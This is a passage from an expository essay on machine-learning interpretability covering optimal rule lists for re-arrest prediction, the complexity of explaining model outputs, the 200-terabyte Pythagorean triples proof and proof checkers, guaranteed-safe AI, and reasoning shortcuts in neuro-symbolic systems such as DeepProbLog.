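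Rudin generalises from cases like this, calling it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team improved accuracy much more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and trying again.

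Her evidence is from 2018 or earlier, and neural networks for tables have improved since. Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, reported that their pretrained network, TabPFN, beat earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The Florida data would fit that limit. The result weakens any general claim that simple models lose no accuracy on tables, but an average over many datasets doesn't show how much a network would gain on the Florida data. The inputs can also limit accuracy. If two people have the same age, sex and record and only one is charged again, no model given only those facts can predict both outcomes correctly.

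### How CORELS searches

CORELS starts with a collection of possible conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male", and looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The designer chooses λ, the penalty for each added rule. The researchers set it to 0.005 for re-arrest, so an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to offset its penalty, which is about 31 of the 6,217 people in a training set. The final "otherwise" line doesn't count as a rule.

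There were about 122 conditions to choose from, which allows about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules (122 × 121 × 120) and about 25 billion lists of five. Older methods usually add whichever rule looks best at each step, so nobody knows how far their result is from the best possible list. CORELS instead uses branch and bound, which can discard huge numbers of lists without examining each one.

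The method works because the first matching rule decides each case, so later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of cases. Its score is 0.335 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.350. Now suppose the program tries the first two rules of another list, and they alone misclassify 34.2% of cases. Even if the rest of that list made no mistakes, its score would be at least 0.342 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.352. The program can therefore discard every list that begins with those two rules, including 120 lists of three rules, 14,280 lists of four, and so on.

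Other shortcuts also shorten the search. One counts the errors that no model could avoid because people with identical recorded facts had different outcomes. On the Florida data, CORELS typically found the best list within a second or two and took about a minute to prove that no other list was better. When Angelino and colleagues turned off the shortcut that counts unavoidable errors, the program ran for more than two hours and used up about 250 gigabytes of memory without finishing.

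The proof shows only that no rule list made from these conditions has a lower R on the training data at this value of λ. It doesn't cover accuracy on new cases. People chose the conditions, the age brackets and the penalty for each rule, and different choices could produce a different list.

### Other lists that are just as good

Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS again with only age and prior offences as inputs. It produced the same list for all ten training sets:

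1. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is under 25 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

This list is also about as accurate as COMPAS, but it reverses both of the earlier predictions. It predicts that Tom will not be re-arrested, because he has no prior offences, and that Anna will be, because she is under 25 and has three. Even with sex included, the prediction for Anna depends on the training sample. Seven of the ten training sets gave a list like the first one, while three gave a list with an extra rule that covers her, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences.

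Researchers call the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin uses this idea to explain why accurate, interpretable models might be common. Many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, and if the set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. She offers this as a theory, citing as evidence that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

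She sees the variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. It is less welcome for Tom and Anna. Each list fully and faithfully explains its own prediction, but reading one list doesn't reveal that an equally good one would have given the opposite prediction.

Rudin suggests two laws. One would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the stronger proposal so that the organisation has the burden of proving that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. A CORELS certificate can settle part of that question for one kind of rule list, but nobody can search every kind of model that someone might find interpretable.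 The weaker law looks more practical because it needs only a fair comparison.

### What people do with a clear model

These proposals assume that people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption in a series of preregistered, randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants saw models that behaved identically and differed only in how many input features they had and whether their workings were visible or hidden.

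People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output. This is roughly what Lipton calls simulatability, and a short rule list should do well on it. But the researchers did not find that people followed the model more closely when doing so would have helped them. People who could see inside the model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

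This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a busy judge to catch a transparent model's errors. It is a weaker objection to publishing models, because the experiments were about deciding case after case with a prediction on the screen, and a lawyer or researcher who spends a week looking for unfair rules is doing a different job.

### What it costs to explain an answer

A reader who doesn't want to study the whole model can ask a program specific questions about one decision. Some kinds of model make these questions much harder to answer than others. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, propose to measure interpretability this way. They compare three kinds of model that take yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no answer:

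- A *free binary decision diagram* is a flowchart of questions that never asks the same question twice on one route. Decision trees are a special case.
- A *perceptron* is a linear model. It adds up weighted facts and says yes if the total reaches a threshold.
- A *multilayer perceptron* is an ordinary neural network with layers of neurons between input and output.

They ask four questions about each:

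- *Minimum change required*: can changing at most k facts reverse the answer? A refused applicant might want to know this.
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: is there a set of at most k facts about this person that guarantees the answer, whatever the other facts are?
- *Check sufficient reason*: does this particular set of facts guarantee the answer?
- *Count completions*: if some facts are fixed and the rest are open, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes?

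The table shows how hard each question is in the worst case.

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A PTIME problem can be solved in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so a computer can usually solve it in practice. No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and most researchers believe none exists, although a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. coNP-complete problems are similar, except that a computer can quickly check a counterexample rather than a solution. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than these, and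 that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are even harder.

Multilayer networks are never the easiest of the three, which supports the usual view of them, but the decision diagram, the most symbolic, isn't always the easiest either. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, but easy for a linear model. Suppose a linear model outputs yes when 4a + 2b + c is at least 3.5, and a, b and c are all 1 for a particular person. The program ranks the facts by how strongly they push towards yes, keeps the top one and sets the others to 0, the worst case. Since 4 + 0 + 0 is still above 3.5, a alone is enough. A tree has no such ranking, because how much a fact matters depends on which branch the person is on.

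Counting, by contrast, is easier for a tree than for a linear model. In a tree, a program can start at the endpoints and add up the totals on the way to the top. In a linear model, it has to count all the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, although Barceló and colleagues show that it can get a good estimate quickly.

*Even-if Explanations* (2024) adds the question of how many facts could change without changing the answer. This is again easier to determine for decision diagrams and linear models than for multilayer networks.

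Architecture also matters among neural networks. Barceló and colleagues report that, for networks whose weights have limited precision, the minimum change is harder to find with 36 layers than with 6, if a standard but unproven assumption about complexity holds.

They don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they say their results depend on the choice of questions and describe the worst case. The comparison also leaves out how large each model has to be. To check whether the number of "yes" answers out of 20 is even, a decision tree needs over a million endpoints, the same size as Lipton's example. A decision diagram needs only 39 questions because its branches can merge.

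### Conditions that a path doesn't need

Even in a small tree, the path to an answer can be a poor explanation of it. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, discuss a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a post. It has four paths:

1. The post is long: skips.
2. The post is short and starts a new thread: reads.
3. The post is short, a follow-up, and by a known author: reads.
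4. The post is short, a follow-up, and by an unknown author: skips.

A short follow-up by a known author takes path 3, so the answer seems to have three reasons. But a short post by a known author that starts a new thread also gets "reads", through path 2, so it makes no difference that this post is a follow-up. Path 4 also has a redundant condition, because a follow-up by an unknown author gets "skips" whether it is short or long. Even in a tree with only three questions, half the paths include a condition that the answer doesn't depend on.

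The path is still an accurate record of what the program checked, but it isn't the shortest explanation of the result, and a reader may wrongly conclude that every condition on it mattered. In an example from Izza and colleagues, unnecessary conditions distract a physician from the symptoms that are crucial for a diagnosis. The first re-arrest list has the same problem. Rule 1 mentions sex, so Anna might think that being a woman helped her, but a 24-year-old man with three prior offences would have got the same prediction.

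Choosing a better tree doesn't reliably solve the problem. Izza and colleagues prove that for some functions, even the smallest possible tree has redundant conditions, and that the redundant part can be arbitrarily larger than the explanation. They also found redundancy in trees from textbooks, trees built by several learning algorithms, and trees that other researchers had optimised to be sparse.

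A program can remove the redundancy quickly. It goes along the path, drops each condition in turn, and puts it back if the remaining conditions no longer guarantee the answer. This produces a set from which no condition can be removed, but a different set with fewer conditions may exist. Finding the smallest such set is the problem listed in the table as the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-complete for trees. The quick result is usually good enough for a human reader, but it means that even a decision tree can need a separate tool to explain its answers well.

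Checking that someone understands a whole model takes more work than explaining one answer. Barbiero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* that the work of verifying interpretability grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a person's expectation might differ from the model's output in any of 1,048,576 cases. They propose breaking the reasoning into small steps that people can check separately. If each step combines two yes-or-no values into one, 20 inputs require 19 steps with four cases each, or 76 cases in total. The values passed between steps have to mean something to the person checking them, which is also the aim of the concept layers in some hybrid systems.

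## A 200-terabyte proof that can be checked but not read

Small steps help a reader only if there are not too many of them. In 2016, three computer scientists published a proof of almost 200 terabytes, made up entirely of small, explicit steps.

The proof is about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4, 5 (9 + 16 = 25) and 5, 12, 13. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether someone could colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 has to be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 has to be red. Most numbers that appear in triples belong to more than one, so each choice limits later ones.

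The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for the answer in the 1980s. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that the answer is no. A valid colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, and a computer can check it in a second. The 200-terabyte proof was needed to show that none exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

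### From a colouring to a formula

The researchers used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a list of true-or-false conditions hold together. They gave each number i a variable xᵢ, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 then produces two conditions, called clauses:

- x₃ or x₄ or x₅ (at least one is red)
- not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅ (at least one is blue)

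There are 9,472 triples among the numbers up to 7,825, which makes 18,944 clauses. A program of only 19 lines wrote them all out.

The researchers then simplified the list by dropping any triple containing a number that appeared in no other triple. The number 3, for instance, appears only in 3, 4, 5. If 4 and 5 end up the same colour, they could give 3 the other colour afterwards. Without that triple, 5 appears only in 5, 12, 13, so that triple can go too. Repeating this step removed 2,136 triples and left 3,745 numbers to colour. Finally, they fixed the number 2,520 as red, which they could do because swapping the two colours throughout a valid colouring gives another valid one.

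### A million cases

There are 2^7825 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, far more than there are particles in the universe. A SAT solver rules out large groups of colourings at once instead of trying each one. *The Science of Brute Force*, a review article about the method, demonstrates this on the easier problem of colouring the numbers 1 to 9 so that no three different numbers with a + b = c are all the same colour.

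Suppose 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 must be red because 1 + 2 = 3, and 4 must be red because 1 + 3 = 4. That makes 6 blue (2 + 4 = 6), which makes 7 red (1 + 6 = 7) and 9 red (3 + 6 = 9). But 2 + 7 = 9, and all three are red. This case eliminates all 128 colourings in which 1 and 3 are blue. Five more cases eliminate the other 384.

For the triples problem, the researchers combined two kinds of solver. One split the problem into cases by fixing the colours of carefully chosen numbers, and the other looked for a contradiction in each case. They began with exactly one million cases, each fixing 12 to 49 choices, and split those into billions of smaller ones. The work took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores, and checking the proof took another 16,000 hours. The proof still took up 14 terabytes after compression, so the team published a 68-gigabyte file of the cases instead.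 Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours.

### Asking why 7,825 is the limit

Each line of the proof adds a clause or deletes one. To check most additions, a program assumes that the new clause is false and follows the forced choices, as in the example with 1 to 9. If it reaches a contradiction, the clause is valid. A person can do this for any line, and the record of the reasoning is complete. In Creel's terms, the proof has close to full run transparency.

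The proof fails Lipton's test of simulatability because nobody can step through it in reasonable time. Reading it at a thousand characters a minute without a break would take roughly 380,000 years. Heule and his co-authors don't think the reader would learn much. They write that, from a human point of view, proofs from SAT solvers are "a giant heap of random information".

They do give a partial reason for the limit. With 2,520 fixed as red, 2,304 numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. Two of these, 5,180 and 5,865, are always red, and another two, 625 and 7,800, are always blue. But

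5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825².

The first equation requires 7,825 to be blue, and the second requires it to be red. This contradiction is easy to follow, but it is harder to explain why 5,180 always has to be red. The only known answer is that a computer ruled out blue. *How Hard Really Is SAT* (2016), a blog post, lists the seven triples in which 7,825 is the largest number and finds nothing in them that explains why the limit falls there. MYCIN's tetracycline rule also lacked its reason, but a doctor could supply it, whereas no expert has a better explanation for 7,825.

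There may be no proof short enough for a person to read. In *Everything's Bigger in Texas*, Heule suggests that even the shortest proof could be longer than a terabyte. But the length of the first proof is weak evidence for this. A SAT solver also settled one case of the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns how evenly a sequence of +1s and −1s can stay balanced, with a proof of about a gigabyte. Mathematicians later found a conventional proof of the general result, although the exact limit in that case, 1,161, still depends on the computer proof.

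Tools can also make a computer proof easier to understand. In *Brute trust* (2018), Heule describes work on how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that any two points exactly one unit apart have different colours. Aubrey de Grey had found an arrangement of 1,581 points for which four colours aren't enough. Heule used programs that remove unnecessary parts of proofs to find such an arrangement with 553 points. He admits that this is still hard for a person to comprehend. The problem doesn't involve a neural network, but it still took a separate tool to make the reasoning more readable.

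### Proofs too long to survey

Philosophers were arguing about proofs like this long before 2016. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They reduced the problem to 1,482 configurations and had a computer check each one.

*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs Thomas Tymoczko's 1979 objection to the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. Tymoczko argued that a proof is traditionally something that convinces people and that they can survey and write out in formal logic. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof in a lifetime, so mathematicians have to rely on the machine, and their confidence in it rests on empirical facts about how it works. He concluded that the proof contains something like an experiment,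 so mathematicians know the theorem partly from experience.

Secco and Pereira point out that he uses "survey" loosely, sometimes for grasping a proof as a whole and sometimes for checking every step. They suggest using Bassler's distinction between global surveyability, which is seeing that the steps suffice to prove the theorem, and local surveyability, which is being able to verify each step. A person can understand the plan of the triples proof, in which the cases cover every colouring and each leads to a contradiction, but can't verify all the steps. Understanding the plan also doesn't explain why the limit is 7,825, since the plan would be the same if the limit were another number.

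Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A mathematician's proof that a reader can't follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense. Detlefsen and Luker accepted that computer calculations are partly empirical but said the same of calculations by hand. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know a theorem proved by computer only partly by deduction, but thought a computer's report of a proof could be more trustworthy than a person's.

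The theorem's history supports Prawitz. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof needed only six configurations and was short enough for anyone in the field to read, but nobody found its mistake for 11 years. Appel remembered that in a 1977 audience, people over 40 didn't believe a proof by computer, while people under 40 didn't believe one that contained 700 pages of hand calculations.

Mathematicians can trust the four-colour theorem, but the search for a better explanation continues. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), a team published another computer proof in March 2026. It uses 8,202 configurations, compared with 633 in a 1997 version. The larger set lets a computer handle many configurations at once and so colour maps much faster. Finding it also revealed new structure in the graphs that represent maps. Carsten Thomassen, one of the team, still wants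 a proof that doesn't use a computer.

### Trusting the checker

Defenders of computer proofs now have a more specific reply to Tymoczko. They can argue that people don't need to read the proof or trust the program that found it, as long as they understand the program that checks it.

Heule became interested in proof checkers because of a bug. His colleague Armin Biere had tested a technique in one of the world's best solvers on a million small problems without finding an error. After studying the code for a few weeks, Heule constructed a solvable formula that the technique would report as having no solution. The mistake was in the idea behind the technique, so more tests of the same kind might never have exposed it. Since 2013, entrants in the international SAT competitions have had to supply a proof whenever they claim a problem has no solution.

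A checker can be much simpler than a solver because it doesn't have to search. Researchers have also proved checkers correct using proof assistants, which are programs for writing and verifying formal mathematics. In *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture*, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2017) explain that an assistant such as Coq has a small kernel that people can inspect and that checks every proof. If another part of the program builds a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it.

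The triples result still had a gap. The checkers had shown that a certain formula has no solution, but nobody had formally shown that the formula represents the question about colouring numbers. The formula came from the 19-line program, which people had only inspected. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp stated the original problem in Coq and proved that the formula represents it and that splitting the problem into cases was valid. The University of Southern Denmark's project page, *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, gives the total as 1,000,001 formulas, one for each case and another to show that the cases cover every possibility.

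Georges Gonthier had met the same difficulty with the four-colour theorem. In *Formal Proof* (2008), he recalls proving in 2000 that part of the program met its specification, then wondering whether the specification was right. He decided he had to formalise the whole theorem, and finished in 2005. He found new mathematics in the process, because writing down every step made him look for symmetries and simplifications to reduce the work. For example, he first proved that a checking procedure was correct, and could then deal with 20 million cases in a proof of two short lines. A reader can study the general argument instead of the cases. The triples proof is just as explicit, but nobody organised its steps for a reader.

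Heule acknowledges that a checker can't explain why a result is true. He imagines two designs for a critical system, only one of which a computer can prove safe. People would choose that design, he writes, "even though we don't know why" it is safe. This is reasonable when deciding whether to use the design, but understanding matters more when the question changes. For example, nobody knows whether a limit exists with three colours instead of two, only that it would have to be above ten million. Knowing that the two-colour limit is 7,825 doesn't help answer that question.

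### A neural network proposes and a program checks

Marra and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as a prominent example of combining networks with symbolic tools. A bad suggestion from its network wastes time but can't make Lean accept a false theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its models, many of them with Lean proofs. Readers don't have to trust the model's reasoning in those proofs, but mathematicians have to check the arguments in the other manuscripts themselves.

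As with AlphaProof, readers can inspect the Lean proof but not the search that produced it, since the proof omits the attempts the network abandoned. The proof may be enlightening if its lemmas express recognisable ideas, or it may be as unhelpful as the triples proof, and Lean will accept it either way. Someone also has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one the manuscript claims in English, because a wrong definition can make a valid proof establish a different theorem.

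Like a neural network, the symbolic solver depended on numbers that nobody could fully explain. When Heule and his co-authors first tried to solve the triples problem, they estimated a run time of 300,000 processor hours. They cut this to 35,000 by adjusting the rule that chose which number to split on, including three constants that they tuned by hand to 8, 550 and 25. They call these "magic" constants and justify them by how well they worked. A person can read the rule but can't see from it why 550 is a good value. A neural network has vastly more numbers like these, and training sets them. *The Science of Brute Force* also says that nobody can tell in advance whether a solver will succeed on a given problem.

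### Proofs about the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose using checkable proofs to make AI systems safe. Their approach combines three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it won't. The system could be a neural network that nobody understands, because people would rely on the proof, as they do with the triples problem.

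The main objection is that people would have to understand the specification and the world model. This is easy for the triples problem, since the specification fits in one sentence and the "world" is arithmetic. But suppose a company proves its warehouse robot will never hit anyone, using a world model in which people walk upright at no more than two metres a second. If a worker trips and falls in front of the robot, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover the fall. An engineer might have noticed the omission by reading the model. But a model that includes falling, crouching and everything else people do in warehouses could be too large to read, and if a neural network learned the model from data, the model's contents would be in the network's weights.

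Supporters can reply that an explicit model at least gives engineers something to test and criticise, and that a limited guarantee is better than none. The approach looks most practical when the guarantees are limited. Marra and colleagues describe *shields*, which check an AI system's proposed actions against a formal specification and block or change those that violate it. When full certification is too difficult, they suggest probability bounds, proofs about individual components, or guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions. As of October 2026, their list of research challenges still included establishing when guarantees about the parts extend to the whole system.

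They also warn that a system can provably satisfy its specification without doing what the user wanted, which is how reasoning shortcuts arise in hybrid systems. A shield's guarantee also depends on assumptions about perception. The warehouse robot's shield can keep the robot away from people only if the shield has their locations, which in practice often come from a neural network.

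## Networks joined to logic: adding handwritten digits

The warehouse robot's shield applies explicit rules to locations that a network supplies. Researchers have studied this arrangement most closely on a much simpler task, adding two handwritten digits. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) presented a programming language of the same name for building such systems. In its digit program, a neural network turns each image into a symbol and a logic rule adds the symbols. The designer writes the rule, and training sets the network's roughly 44,000 weights.

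### How the program adds two images

In words, the one-line rule is that images X and Y have the sum Z if X shows the digit A, Y shows the digit B, and Z is A + B. The network takes one image at a time and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

Suppose it gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5. It gives the second image 0.7 for a 5 and 0.3 for a 3. Two combinations make 8, so the program multiplies within each combination and adds the results:

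P(sum = 8) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

In the same way, a sum of 6 gets 0.24 and a sum of 10 gets 0.14. The program answers 8, and a reader can see which digits it used and how much each combination contributed.

Each training example is a pair of images labelled only with their sum. If the correct sum is 8, training adjusts the network to raise the probability of 8 above 0.62. The program calculates how much that probability depends on each of the network's outputs, and the usual training procedure then adjusts the weights. Raising the probability that the first image is a 3 raises the probability of 8 by 0.7 times as much, because 0.7 is the probability that the second image is a matching 5. For a 5 in the first image, the factor is only 0.3. Training therefore favours the reading that the network already rates as more likely, as long as it gives the correct sum.

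Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog, which was given the rule for addition, with an ordinary network that took both images side by side as input and chose one of the 19 possible sums. The rule helped DeepProbLog learn faster and become more accurate than the network. After a small change to the rules, it could also add three-digit numbers, although it had trained only on single digits.

### Right sums from the wrong digits

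Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, used a smaller version of the task. It has only the digits 0 to 4, and the training set contains only four sums:

- 0 + 0 = 0
- 0 + 1 = 1
- 2 + 3 = 5
- 2 + 4 = 6

The first sum forces the network to read 0 as 0, and the second then forces it to read 1 as 1. The other two sums allow more than one reading of their digits. Suppose the network reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. It computes the third sum as 3 + 2 = 5 and the fourth as 3 + 3 = 6. All four answers are right, so training has nothing left to correct. Given a 3 and a 4, however, this network reads them as 2 and 3 and answers 5 instead of 7.

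The trace for that answer is "the first image is 2, the second image is 3, and 2 + 3 = 5", which accurately records valid reasoning. A person who checks the trace against the images would notice the mistake immediately, which is an advantage over a network that outputs only "5". But a person who has only the trace has no reason to doubt it. The output called "3" got its name from its position in a list, so Drew McDermott's warning about names such as UNDERSTAND applies to it too.

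The researchers trained DeepProbLog and two other hybrid systems on the four sums. All three got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. The systems got almost every sum wrong on pairs of digits that weren't in the training set.

### When a rule allows shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formal account of these reasoning shortcuts. Let g be the true digits in an example and let β be the rule, which here adds them. Let α be a relabelling, meaning a function from the true digits to the digits that the network reports. A relabelling gets every training answer right if

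β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training set.

The correct reading always satisfies this condition. Any other relabelling that satisfies it is a shortcut, and training does not favour the correct reading over shortcuts because they all score equally well. The account assumes that each image has one true reading and that the rule gives one answer for each set of symbols.

With five digits there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible relabellings. The four training sums rule out all but three:

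| True digit | Correct reading | First shortcut | Second shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

This count depends on the architecture, because it assumes the same network reads each image separately. A network that takes in both images at once can read a digit differently depending on the digit next to it. It has one way to make a sum of 0, two ways to make 1, four ways to make 5 and three ways to make 6, which gives 1 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 relabellings of the training pairs.

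Marconato and colleagues trained three hybrid systems on digit addition with every possible pair in the training set. Between 83% and 100% of the accurate models learned a shortcut when they read both images together, but none did when they read them separately. The training set includes sums such as 3 + 3 = 6, which a network that reads each image separately can get right only by reading 3 as 3. The original DeepProbLog program also reads each image separately, so it avoids the problem if its training pairs are varied enough.

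Reading the digits separately doesn't help with every rule. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that tests whether two bits differ. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, its answers stay the same, however much data it trains on. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts in general to symmetries of this kind in the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues provide a program that designers can use to count a task's shortcuts before training a network on it.

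### Pedestrians and red lights

The same thing can happen when the symbols stand for people and traffic lights. In a driving task called BDD-OIA, a network takes a dashcam image and outputs which of 21 concepts are present, such as a green light or a pedestrian. Rules then determine whether the car may go forward, stop, or turn left or right. Under one rule, the car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that outputs "red light" whenever a pedestrian is present will therefore make the car stop at the right times.

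An engineer might then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. If the network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, the rules allow the ambulance to continue. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) points out that such an error shows up only when a later task reuses the concepts.

The ambulance is a thought experiment about a mistake that the rules permit. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues measured how well DeepProbLog recognised the concepts in real dashcam images. They used the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases and is 100 for a perfect system. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts. For some actions, it assigned the same set of concepts to all the different scenes.

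Bortolotti and colleagues later compared several kinds of system on tasks designed to allow shortcuts. In their digit task, the training pairs contain either two even digits or two odd ones. The even sums are 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. A network can get all four right by misreading every digit, taking 0 for 1, 2 for 3, 4 and 6 for 5, and 8 for 7. The traffic task uses computer-generated scenes, so the researchers could also test the systems under the ambulance's rules.

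The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs, on a scale of 0 to 100. Logic Tensor Networks are another hybrid system. CLIP is a network pretrained on images and their captions. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then learns how to combine them into an answer.

| System | Digit sums | Digits | Traffic actions | Traffic concepts | Actions under ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
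| DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 | 5 | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 89 | 44 | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary network | 57 | 7 | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP | 62 | 4 | 90 | 43 | 81 |

DeepProbLog was the best at adding digits but among the worst at recognising them. Its symbols were hardly better than the concepts extracted from the ordinary network, and noise from the extraction method may have lowered the ordinary network's score. The explicit rules did help when the traffic rules changed, since DeepProbLog lost 18 points while the ordinary network lost 46. However, the network using CLIP lost only 9, so pretraining helped more than the logic did.

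### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A hybrid system such as DeepProbLog usually learns its symbols only from the final answers, whereas a concept bottleneck model also learns from concepts that people have labelled. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and used such models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to identify birds. The bird model first predicts properties such as wing colour, then uses them to predict the species. The last step is often a weighted sum, so a reader can see how much each property contributed. Some language models now also have a layer of named concepts.

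The labels tie each concept to its name, but they don't prevent the concept from carrying other information. Researchers call this *leakage*. Suppose two species both have yellow wings, and the model gives "yellow wings" a value of 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. A person would read both values as yes, but the last step can learn that values above 0.95 indicate the second species. The explanation "it has yellow wings" is then true but omits the difference in values that the model used to tell the species apart.

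Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model classified digits as even or odd using only two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For the other eight digits, the correct value of both concepts is always no, so the correct values can't distinguish even digits from odd ones. The model still did clearly better than chance because the exact values it predicted for the concepts contained information about the image.

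Named concepts also let an expert correct the model. A radiologist who sees that it has missed a bone spur can correct that concept and have the model recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true ones, and the models made fewer errors on both the X-rays and the birds. Leakage can undermine such a correction. If someone changes "yellow wings" from 0.91 to 1, the concept is now correct, but the higher value may make the last step more likely to predict the second species.

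Bottlenecks can also reduce accuracy. In the comparison by Bortolotti and colleagues, the concept bottleneck model scored highest on concepts but lowest on traffic actions. The researchers think its last step was too simple to express the traffic rules. One variant for the dashcam task adds unlabelled concepts. It scored 70.8 for actions, close to DeepProbLog, and 62.1 for the named concepts. But each decision then depends partly on the unnamed concepts, which a reader can't interpret any better than h₁ in the loan network.

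### Making the symbols mean what they should

The surest way to prevent shortcuts is for people to label every concept in every training example, which leaves only the correct reading. This is expensive and depends on good labels. With concept labels, DeepProbLog's concept score on the dashcam images rose from 39.4 to 60.5, while its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Left turns remained a problem because the labels for many images wrongly marked the relevant concepts as absent, and the network learned to predict the same.

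A few labels can help when researchers combine them with other measures. On the task with even and odd digits, labelling some of the concepts left DeepProbLog's digit score at 0.1. The score rose to 88.0 when Marconato and colleagues also penalised the network for using only a few of the ten digits, and to 96.2 when the system also had to reconstruct the image from its symbols and a description of the handwriting. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes a form of labelling that takes less work, with one labelled image per digit. In principle this is enough to choose between readings that give the same sum.

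Another remedy is to train the network on a second task that uses the same symbols. If the network also has to multiply the digits, both shortcuts above fail. The first still gets 2 × 3 right, because 3 × 2 is also 6, but it turns 2 × 4 into 3 × 3 = 9. The second turns 2 × 3 into 4 × 1 = 4. In a similar experiment without digit labels, DeepProbLog's digit score was 0.0 after training on sums, 37.6 after training on products and 99.8 after training on both.

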